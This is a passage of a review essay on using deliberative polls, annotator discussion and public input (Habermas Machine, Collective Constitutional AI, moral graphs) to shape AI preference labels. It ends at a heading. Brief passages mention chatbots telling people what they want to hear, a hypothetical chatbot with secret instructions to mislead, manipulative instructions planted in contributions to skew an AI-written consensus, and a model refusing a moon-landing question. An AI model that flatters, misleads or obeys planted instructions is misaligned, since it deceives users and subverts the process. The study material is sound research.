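*DeliberationBench* uses opinion changes in deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to think about it. If talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, they treat this as initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is desirable.

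Researchers took 65 proposals from the Meta forum and three America in One Room events held between 2019 and 2022. They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six chatbots released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

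People who discussed the topic with a chatbot changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of this change is probably because people answer the same question inconsistently. But the average change on each proposal was positively correlated with the change in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for political questions and 0.01 for AI questions). Changes after the travel conversations had no such correlation, so talking to a chatbot about any topic doesn't explain the result.

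Conversations with a chatbot did not reduce disagreement as the polls had. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly in the conversations.

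Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, the results give a developer reason to doubt that private conversations with a chatbot can replace discussion among raters. These conversations may move average opinion in a similar direction, but they don't seem to bring opposing groups together.

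More fundamentally, the benchmark is limited as a test of desirable influence because it compares the direction in which opinions move, and an honest argument and a lie can move them the same way. At America in One Room, Democratic support for the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. A chatbot that invented a huge cost for the programme could also turn people against it, and its influence would match the poll's.

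A correlation can also miss a uniform bias. Suppose that a deliberative poll changed average support for four proposals by +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1 points, and a chatbot changed it by +3, +2.5, +1.5 and +1. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot raised support for two proposals that lost support in the poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating proposals on which the poll and the chatbot move support in opposite directions, which would reveal the bias here.

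The experiment doesn't show that the benchmark can identify a harmful chatbot. All six chatbots had minimal instructions, and their effects on opinion were very similar. A stronger test would have included a chatbot with secret instructions to mislead people or promote one party's views. Without that comparison, a good result could mean either that the chatbots influence people well or that the benchmark is too easy to pass.

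The standard also depends on the polls themselves. About half the proposals came from the Meta forum, and Meta makes one of the six chatbots, Llama 4 Scout. If the forum's briefing had favoured developers' interests, a chatbot with the same bias would have scored better on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no briefing can be completely neutral and that the polls will become outdated. They also warn developers not to train chatbots to match the polls, since a chatbot could sometimes give people better information than the organisers did.

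### From opinions about rules to labels on answers

A change in policy opinion may have little effect on preference labels. Suppose that discussion raises support for making chatbots inoffensive by default from 50% to 60% of raters, and that this rule decides which answer they prefer in 5% of comparisons. Only 0.5% of all labels would change. The effect on those comparisons could still matter, because an even split would become a 60–40 majority, and the learned difference in score between the two answers would rise from 0 to 0.41.

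Even this calculation depends on raters applying the rule consistently. People who agree that chatbots should be inoffensive may disagree about whether a particular joke is offensive, and discussing the general rule may not settle that. To measure how deliberation affects labels, researchers would need participants to compare actual chatbot answers both before and after discussing the rule.

Average opinion can also change both because people switch sides and because they hold the same view more or less strongly. At America in One Room, Democrats' average support for DACA rose by half a point, but the share in favour rose only from 89% to 95%. Among Republicans, that share rose from 36% to 61%. A label that records only which option someone prefers would capture much more of the Republicans' change than the Democrats'.

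Labels collected after deliberation can be less accurate about what the public thinks now. Before the weekend in Dallas, 23% of Republican participants wanted the United States to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and afterwards 62% did. A model that used the later figure to predict the views of Republicans who had not deliberated would be off by about 39 percentage points. The later figure is more useful for predicting what people would think after learning about the issue, although a different briefing might have produced a different figure.

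## Discussion among annotators compared with independent labels

Some annotation projects have let raters discuss the items they label, a task closer to reward modelling than debating policy is. On items with a checkable answer, discussion appears to have corrected mistakes that remained after a vote among independent raters. On other items, it mostly changed the criteria raters applied, so it is harder to tell whether the labels improved.

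### Retina specialists who discussed their disagreements

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, from photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade the same photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they reached a consensus.

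The majority grade from the independent labels matched the consensus on 94% of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade. The consensus was more severe on 97 of the other 113. In total, 210 photographs were moderate or worse by consensus. Each specialist alone had identified between 74% and 82% of these cases, and the majority grade had identified 185 (88.1%). Of the 25 cases missed by the majority grade, 22 had been graded "none".

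The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so at least one of them must have differed from the majority on each of the 113 photographs whose grade changed. Discussion gave dissenters a chance to persuade the others. But if all three specialists overlooked the same damage, they never discussed it.

Adding more doctors to the vote would not have found the missing cases. Three ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and the majority of all six doctors caught 178 of the 210 cases, or 85%. The ophthalmologists were less specialised than the other three doctors and did not take part in the consensus used as the answer key.

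Much of the discussion was about things one specialist could point out to another, such as dust on a camera lens, which can look like a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of disease). The specialists also found that they used different thresholds between grades, and agreed on more precise definitions. For a related condition, some had been counting fatty deposits within two "disc diameters" of the centre of the retina, while the protocol's limit was one. A vote would have favoured the more common rule without revealing that the specialists were using different ones.

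These figures are biased towards discussion because the answer key is the specialists' own consensus. Whenever discussion changed the majority's grade, the original grade counts as wrong, even if it was right. A fairer test would compare both grades with a more detailed scan, the patient's later health or a second panel's consensus. Still, most of the changes were plausibly corrections, since a specialist can usually confirm an overlooked lesion once a colleague points to it.

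### How much discussion improved the models

Krause and colleagues used consensus grades to help develop a new model. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random photograph with the disease higher than a random photograph without it. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.942 with an earlier model to 0.986 with the new one, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 5.8% to 1.4%.

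Discussion explains at most part of the improvement. None of the roughly 1.6 million photographs in the training set had a consensus grade. The researchers used consensus grades for only 3,737 other photographs, which helped them choose settings such as image resolution. The new model also had more training data, a newer architecture and sharper images. Sharper images alone raised the earlier model's AUC from 0.942 to 0.960. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers would have had to develop a second model in the same way but use majority grades to choose the settings.

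The size of the improvement also depended on the answer key. Measured against the specialists' majority grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to the same final value of 0.986.

Consensus grades made it easier to see which changes improved the model. When the task was to detect even mild disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus grades, but by less than 0.01 against the majority grades. The sharper images probably let the model detect microaneurysms that the majority had overlooked, which would have counted as errors against the majority grades. A developer could similarly train reward models on ordinary labels and have annotators discuss only a small test set, used to choose between the models.

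*A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of settling disputes over training labels. Two pathologists separately labelled cells in dog tumours as dividing or not. The researchers then made one version of the dataset in which the two pathologists reached a consensus on each disputed cell, and another in which a third pathologist cast the deciding vote.

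The models trained on the two versions did equally well, with F1 scores of 0.790 for consensus and 0.791 for the deciding vote. The F1 score combines missed cells and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed cells)

This result is weak evidence about the effect of discussion, because the pathologists rarely disagreed. In the first round of labelling, they differed on 1,268 of 39,868 cells, or 3.2%. Even if the two methods had settled every dispute differently, about 97% of the labels would have been the same. Aubreville and colleagues also tested each model on labels produced by its own method, so the two scores were measured against different labels. Raters of AI answers disagree far more often (on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, for example), so how a developer settles disputes could matter more there.

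### Crowd workers who argued in pairs

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, tested discussion among ordinary crowd workers on questions with known answers. Their system pairs workers who gave different answers to argue in a chat window. Each can then keep or change their answer. An earlier system, MicroTalk, shows a worker one written argument for the opposing answer and asks them to reconsider.

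The first test had 23 difficult questions about whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. Under the rules, for example, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but a city official doesn't count as having lived in the city. Arguing in pairs raised the workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while the researchers' own version of MicroTalk raised it by 6.8 (p = 0.014).

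The second test was a word puzzle with seven questions, most of which had seven to ten possible answers. The average accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. Conditions were ideal for discussion because the researchers had checked that each question had a single best answer and that they could refute every alternative, and they paid workers a bonus for holding the right answer at the end. When raters disagree about whether a response is too cautious, there is no single best answer for them to find.

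Collecting more independent votes might not have achieved the same result. According to Chen and colleagues, majority voting without argument levels off at about 65% accuracy on questions like those in the first test. In theory, this happens when most people make the same mistake. But the researchers chose these questions because they were hard, and a few extra votes might be enough on easier ones.

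Discussion could be worth the added expense if it taught workers to judge later items better. In the first test, 18% of the changes of mind came from learning about the rules and 79% from being convinced by an argument about the question. Workers then answered four new questions alone. Those who had argued in pairs got 73.9% right, compared with 69.3% for those who had used MicroTalk and 66.7% for those who had done neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

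Discussion in pairs added about 50 cents to the cost of each answer and MicroTalk added about 4 cents, so discussion cost roughly 14 times as much for 2.5 times the gain. Each worker earned 50 cents for a discussion, which took an average of 225 seconds, and 5 cents for a MicroTalk prompt, which took 14 seconds. Workers had about one discussion per question, but only about 0.7 MicroTalk prompts.

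Workers spent much of the time waiting for the other person to reply, so letting them answer messages later could be cheaper. Even so, Chen and colleagues say that a developer who needs training data may do better to collect a larger number of noisy labels. They would save discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

### Turning a discussion into a guideline

Discussion can't settle every disagreement. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a study of discussion among crowd workers. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) cites earlier work in which discussion failed because an item's context was ambiguous or missing. Suppose a comment tells someone to look something up themselves because they are an adult, and ends with "lol". Two raters who can't see the rest of the conversation may disagree about whether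 the comment is rude, but neither has any evidence to show the other. By contrast, two workers who disagree about whether a mayor counts as having lived in her city can look up the rule.

Chen and Zhang try to identify the disagreements that discussion might resolve. Instead of giving one score, each rater marks the range of scores that they would accept. For two raters, the measures work like this:

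ambiguity = average width of the ranges

disagreement = overlap expected by chance − actual overlap

If two raters mark the ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ambiguity is 0.2, the width of each range. The disagreement is the expected overlap for ranges of this width, 20%, minus the actual overlap, which is zero, so it is also 0.2. If both raters had marked 0.2–0.4, the ambiguity would be the same, but the disagreement would be −0.8 because the ranges would overlap completely. Raters receive more context for items with high ambiguity and discuss items with high disagreement.

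The discussion produces a guideline for future raters, not a label. In the experiment, crowd workers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity, then discussed their ratings in groups of two or three. They could not leave a discussion until someone had proposed a guideline. After removing duplicates, the researchers added six guidelines to the instructions for word pairs and five to those for comments. Workers who had not taken part in any discussion then rated the items using the new instructions.

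Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments, but they had no significant effect across all items. Items chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to show less when rated again, even without new guidelines. However, separate raters who received extra context but no guidelines did not disagree significantly less about those items, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Since 10% of 50 items is only five, the exact percentages may not hold for other items.

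Some of the guidelines were hard to apply. One said that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but left raters to decide what is condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made individual raters less certain, perhaps by drawing attention to more ways two words can be similar.

A guideline can also settle a question of values for everyone who labels later. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, were not toxic. A rater who feels threatened by a comment calling for mass deportations might consider it toxic, but would have to ignore the instructions to label it that way. The guideline would raise measured agreement even if the small group that proposed it had made a bad decision.

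### A team that refined its definitions together

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators meet for discussions over weeks. The researchers wanted to label 11,973 online comments for six qualities that can help or harm discussion between opposing groups, such as curiosity, respect and moral outrage. They interviewed candidates and formed two groups of four. In three training sessions, the annotators labelled examples alone and then discussed them, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the definitions of the qualities. The definitions then stayed fixed, but each group met weekly to discuss difficult comments.

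Schmer-Galunder and colleagues report higher agreement among their annotators than traditional annotation produces. Discussion may be one reason, but these annotators also had more training, regular feedback and long-term jobs.

Clearer definitions may explain some of the gain. Before hiring the team, the researchers ran two pilot studies in which crowd workers labelled posts without discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha for the various qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers had refined the definitions. Other details of the pilots may also have differed. A fair test of discussion would give one group of raters the team's final definitions without the meetings.

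The pay could also have encouraged conformity. The researchers raised one group's wage from $15 to $18 an hour because the group worked quickly and had good agreement scores. Annotators who know that agreement affects their pay have a reason to give the answer they expect their colleagues to give, and a weekly meeting helps them predict that answer.

### When a group gives one rating

*Street Review*, a project to assess how inclusive Montréal's streets are, asked 12 residents to rate photographs for accessibility, appearance, practicality and inclusivity. The residents first rated the photographs alone, then discussed them in three focus groups and gave each street a joint rating.

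Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, reports that the joint ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. Some groups reinterpreted a criterion or noticed different details in a photograph, and some people revised their earlier ratings. Mushkani describes these changes in words, so their size and frequency are unclear. He regards the individual and joint ratings as different kinds of evidence, and would record any disagreement that remains after discussion.

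How welcoming a street feels has no correct answer, so ratings made after discussion can't be called more or less accurate than independent ones. But some people may know things that others don't. *Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) describes interviews for the project in which a participant whose mother uses a wheelchair explained that even a few steps meant turning back. Someone who hears this may look at the next photograph differently. If the group then gives a single rating, however, the developer can no longer tell whether the street works for everyone or only for most of the group.

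The project's model kept some of these differences. The researchers averaged participants' scores within each of six groups, including older women, young men and people with impaired mobility, and trained the model to predict each group's scores. With only 12 participants, each group had two people on average, so one person's taste could be mistaken for the view of a whole community.

Discussion narrowed the range of labels in a study of anti-autistic language, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025). Six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled social media posts alone over several rounds, discussed their disagreements, and suggested changes to the labels. When working alone, they asked for finer distinctions, and half of them described certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. As a group, they labelled all of those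 sentences "explicitly anti-autistic" and used only two kinds of label overall, "anti-autistic" and "unrelated". They also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead.

A model trained on the group's labels could learn to associate any mention of autism with abuse. A harmless post about autism is a useful example of acceptable speech, but a developer might discard it if the group labels it "unrelated". Rizvi notes that existing classifiers already tend to flag text about disability as toxic.

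The annotators may have had good reasons for simplifying the labels. They found it hard to distinguish ableist from anti-autistic language, and they agreed most when there were only two categories. They also learned from the discussion. One annotator first labelled a sentence about "atypical" responses in autistic children as implicitly ableist, then changed the label to explicitly ableist after learning more about the belief that there is one normal kind of brain. Collecting a private label from each annotator after the group session would have helped show which changes came from learning and which from caution in front of others.

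Rizvi also had annotators choose the more ableist of two sentences, a task much like giving a preference label. Comparing sentences took twice as long as using a scale and produced the lowest agreement, so replacing ratings with comparisons won't necessarily make a contested judgment easier.

### Costs and lost disagreement

The formats differ greatly in what they cost and in how they treat a rater who disagrees:

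| Format | Payment to raters | Reported result | What happens to a dissenting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one counterargument (MicroTalk) | About 4 cents extra per answer | Accuracy rose by 6.8 points | It stays unless the rater changes it |
| Arguing in pairs (Chen and colleagues) | About 50 cents extra per answer | Accuracy rose by 16.7 points | It stays unless the rater changes it |
| Discussing disputes until everyone agrees (Krause and colleagues) | Not reported | Consensus added 25 cases that the majority had missed | The consensus replaces it |
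| Writing guidelines (Chen and Zhang) | About $400 per task, paid once | Disagreement fell by 11–22% on the most disputed tenth of items | It stays, but a guideline may discourage it |
| Refining definitions and meeting weekly (Schmer-Galunder and colleagues) | About $1.70 per comment in total | Agreement was higher than with traditional methods | It stays, but colleagues may influence it |
| Giving a joint rating (Mushkani) | Not reported | Joint ratings differed from averages | The joint rating replaces it |

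The $400 is the base pay for the 20 people who discussed each task, at $20 each for an hour. The $1.70 assumes that all eight annotators worked their full 17 hours a week for ten weeks at $15 an hour, for a total of $20,400. The $1.70 covers all the labels on a comment, while the figures for the first two formats cover only the extra cost of reconsidering one answer. The tasks and wages also differed, so the table can't show which format gives the best value.

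Writing guidelines can be much cheaper than discussing each item. For 10,000 labels, the discussion behind the guidelines would cost $400, or 4 cents per label, while having raters argue in pairs about every label would cost about $5,000. But arguing in pairs made answers more accurate, while the guidelines only made raters agree more on a few items.

Even a cheap discussion format can lose useful disagreement. Joint ratings and consensus labels do this most directly, though a developer can preserve the disagreement by saving each person's first label. When raters share guidelines and definitions, each still gives a separate label, so the dataset may appear to contain independent opinions even when a small group has already decided what the labels should mean. A developer could detect this effect by having some raters continue to use the old instructions.

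### The missing comparison

None of these teams randomly assigned raters to label alone or after discussion and then compared reward models trained on each set of labels. The evidence about reward models is therefore indirect.

The closest project is LIVS, which Mushkani also describes. In workshops and interviews, residents and community groups in Montréal produced 634 ideas about good public spaces and reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Eighteen people then used these criteria to compare pairs of AI-generated images, and the researchers used DPO to train an image model on 35,510 of the comparisons.

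At a later workshop, residents preferred the trained model's images in 33.3% of 2,100 comparisons, the original model's in 14.3%, and neither in 52.4%. Training therefore helped when residents had a preference, but all the training labels used criteria from the workshops. Comparing this model with one trained on labels that used the researchers' own criteria would have shown how much the workshops contributed.

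Reward-model projects can handle conflicting labels without discussion. In Wen, Lou and colleagues' *CHEEMS* (2025), annotators independently compared Chinese-language answers in sets of three. When their choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), an algorithm grouped the conflicting answers and ranked the group against the rest. A developer could instead ask the annotators whose choices formed each cycle to discuss it, then train a second reward model on their revised labels.

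In a fair experiment, everyone would label the same pairs of answers privately, and then some people, chosen at random, would discuss them. Everyone would then label the pairs again, including those who had no discussion, because people who reconsider alone may also change their minds. The experiment would need many separate discussion groups, since one persuasive member might sway a whole group's labels.

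Reward model developers should compare discussion with spending the same money on more labels. In the first Cicero test, a worker earned 5 cents for an initial answer and 50 cents for a discussion. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 20,000 independent labels or about 1,800 labels with discussion, not counting the cost of training workers. Discussion would have to make each label about 11 times as useful to justify its cost.

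To fairly compare reward models trained on labels from discussion with those trained on independent labels, researchers would need test labels that neither group of raters had produced. For factual questions, they could plant known errors in some of the answers. For questions of taste or values, they could collect private judgments from new people, some of whom had discussed similar questions and some of whom had not. If each model was better only at predicting people like its own raters, this would show that discussion changed whose judgment the model learned, but not that either group's judgment was better.

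## Models trained on the results of public deliberation

Several teams have trained language models on the results of a group process instead of ordinary preference labels. They often call the process deliberation, but in the best-known projects the participants wrote, voted or ranked without talking to one another. These projects are therefore better evidence about how to combine many people's views than about what discussion adds.

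### Writing statements that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write short statements that people with different opinions could all support. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system works as follows:

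1. Each member of a group of four or five privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that member would agree with it. It does this for every member and every candidate.
4. A formula combines the predictions into a group score, and the system chooses the candidate with the highest score.

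During training, participants rated the chosen statements for agreement and quality, and the researchers used these ratings to improve both models. The reward model learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently. Its score for a statement depends on whose opinion it is given, so it can predict that two people will rank the same statements in opposite orders.

The formula in the last step determines how much weight a dissenter's view gets. Suppose the reward model predicts agreement of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one statement, and 5 from all five members for another. The first has the higher average (5.2), but the second is better for the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues mainly used the average. When they tried formulas that favour the least satisfied member, they found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. The candidate statements may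 have been too similar for the choice of formula to affect the ratings.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of the same language model without this training. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, though the opinions' writers had not been trying to find a compromise.

Most of the improvement came from training the language model on statements that people had rated highly for quality, which raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49%. Using the reward model, which predicts each person's reaction, to choose among candidate statements raised the odds by a further 13%.

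The statements reflected the particular group's opinions. The researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, and those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the other members did, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the system further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including those who supplied the training data.

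The Habermas Machine uses its reward model's scores to predict how each person would rank the 16 candidate statements. It then uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, to combine these rankings. Nearly identical candidates can't split the vote under this rule, which is useful because a language model often writes them. The system runs this simulated election several times to produce a few statements, which the participants then rank themselves.

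Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which the group ranks. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group wrote a statement for the other five. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator, or one who could talk to the group.

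The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups preferred the statements from the version that had the critiques.

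Taking part also changed people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five split 3–2 scores 20 and one split 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

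Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change. These groups also wrote no critiques, so the extra thinking involved in writing them could explain part of the difference. But groups with a human mediator wrote no critiques either, and in an exploratory analysis their views converged similarly when they preferred the human's statement. This suggests that reading a good joint statement changes minds, whoever wrote it.

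### What happened to minority views

The machine's statements gave more weight to the minority after the critiques, while the participants themselves moved towards the majority.

To measure the first effect, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated the mixture of majority and minority opinion that would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet the majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

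A developer training a model on the results would therefore have to choose between the joint statement, which gives dissenters slightly more than their share, and private ratings collected afterwards, which would give them less.

The weight of 0.36 is also only an average, so it could arise if half the statements gave the minority no weight and the other half gave it a weight of 0.72. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) makes this objection and calls for methods that guarantee minorities some influence in every group. Outside judges compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators and found no significant difference in how well the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

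Ordinary language models may do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. This may be partly because the models had no critiques to respond to, but the two projects also measured representation differently.

### Whether there was much to disagree about

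*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether the 2022 experiment involved any serious conflict. Everyone in the group was on the same side in about half of the rounds, and the data were not public, so nobody else could check how deep the disagreements were in the other half.

Bakker and colleagues reported that in 41% of the divided rounds, at least one of the model's statements won some degree of agreement from every member of the group. But a round counted as divided if even one person was on the other side, however mildly. A statement can also win support by avoiding the original question. In an example the researchers picked at random from the divided rounds, one participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and two thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, but that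 the authorities should enforce them better and teach people how fast driving affects pollution. This statement included the dissenter's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits.

The objection is weaker against the Habermas Machine, whose data are public. Groups began with a disagreement in 77% of its rounds. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, considered nine questions over three weekly sessions without expert testimony. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not change. The system seems to help with ordinary policy disagreements, but there is little evidence that it helps with entrenched ones.

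Another suspicion is that the machine wins approval by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea on existing data, including the Habermas Machine's. They had a language model play 30 or so people with different viewpoints and judge whether a statement permits or forbids various concrete cases. If a share x of the judgments are that it permits a case, the ambiguity score for that case is

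ambiguity = 4 × x × (1 − x)

An even split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Vaguer statements did not attract broader support, and seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This counts against the suspicion, but the judgments came from simulated people, and Bakker is an author of all three papers.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper criticism by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement that describes its disagreements fairly. That is possible, but the reward model is trained to predict endorsement, so it scores an accurate account of a deep split highly only if people tend to endorse such accounts.

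The method also relies on participants writing in good faith. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how people could skew an AI-written consensus by putting manipulative instructions in their contributions.

### A constitution chosen by vote

The models described so far write statements for small groups, whereas *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used public input to train a general chatbot. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (the "constitution"). The model revises its own answers to follow the principles, and an AI then compares pairs of answers by the same principles to produce preference labels for further training. The public's views therefore reach the reward signal through an AI rater that interprets them.

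Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but could not reply to statements. Moderators removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

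An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.57 and be left out, even though about 83% of all participants would support it.

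This rule protects the smaller group from principles it dislikes, but it removes contested questions from the constitution. The trained model then gets no public guidance on those questions, and the constitution doesn't show that people disagreed. About half of the remaining ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Sana and colleagues later used the public version's principles to score their panel-trained models.

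### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness and the random seed.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
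| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The models were equally capable, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant. The gap in harmlessness was just significant and favoured the standard model. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. (The table in the paper labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

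The clearest benefit is the reduction in bias on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the given information can't answer the question. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

However, the experiment can't show that public participation was necessary. Developers could have added a principle about disability themselves, and the constitutions differed in style and repetition. With only one model per constitution, it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. Training models on constitutions from several separate samples of the public, and on several written by developers, would show whether public constitutions reliably produce less biased models.

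On a test that compares a model's answers with US opinion surveys, the public's model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a chatbot to be impartial may not want it to share their views, so similarity to the public's opinions is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's wishes.

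In some conversations the public's model was more direct. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, and they had no overall measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

Written principles also leave room for interpretation. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. The public may therefore choose a principle that the AI rater then applies in a way many of them would reject.

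### Asking for the values behind a choice

The moral graph is meant to give a model more specific guidance. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes the method, which won a grant from an OpenAI programme for democratic input. Participants first see a difficult request to a chatbot, then a second chatbot interviews them about what the answer should take into account. The interview continues until the second chatbot has written a "values card" that the person accepts. If someone starts with a slogan or a hostile aim, this chatbot looks for a motive behind it that others could relate to, such as protecting one's community.

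Participants then see other people's cards, choose the wisest ones for that request, and say whether another person's value is more comprehensive than their own. Each of these judgments becomes a link in the graph. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, the system can count Alice as supporting Carla's value. The designers planned to train a reward model that finds the part of the graph relevant to a request, identifies the wisest values there, and scores how well an answer applies them.

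But Alice may never have seen Carla's value, and might reject it if she did. The designers recognise a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and would let developers choose how far a vote can pass along such chains. They also say their process is unsuitable for conflicts in which one side must lose. Many disputes about what a chatbot should say may be conflicts of this kind.

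*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports that participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and found the process clarifying. These responses are evidence that participants felt the system had understood them, but not that a model trained on the graph gives better answers.

There is some evidence that interviews can improve a reward model. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, used a language model to interview people and help them reflect on how an AI should behave, then built a separate reward model for each person. These models were more accurate and needed less data than reward models built without the reflection, especially when people's values differed. Each participant talked only to an AI, so the gain came from individual reflection rather than from hearing other people's arguments.

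### Public views on OpenAI's Model Spec

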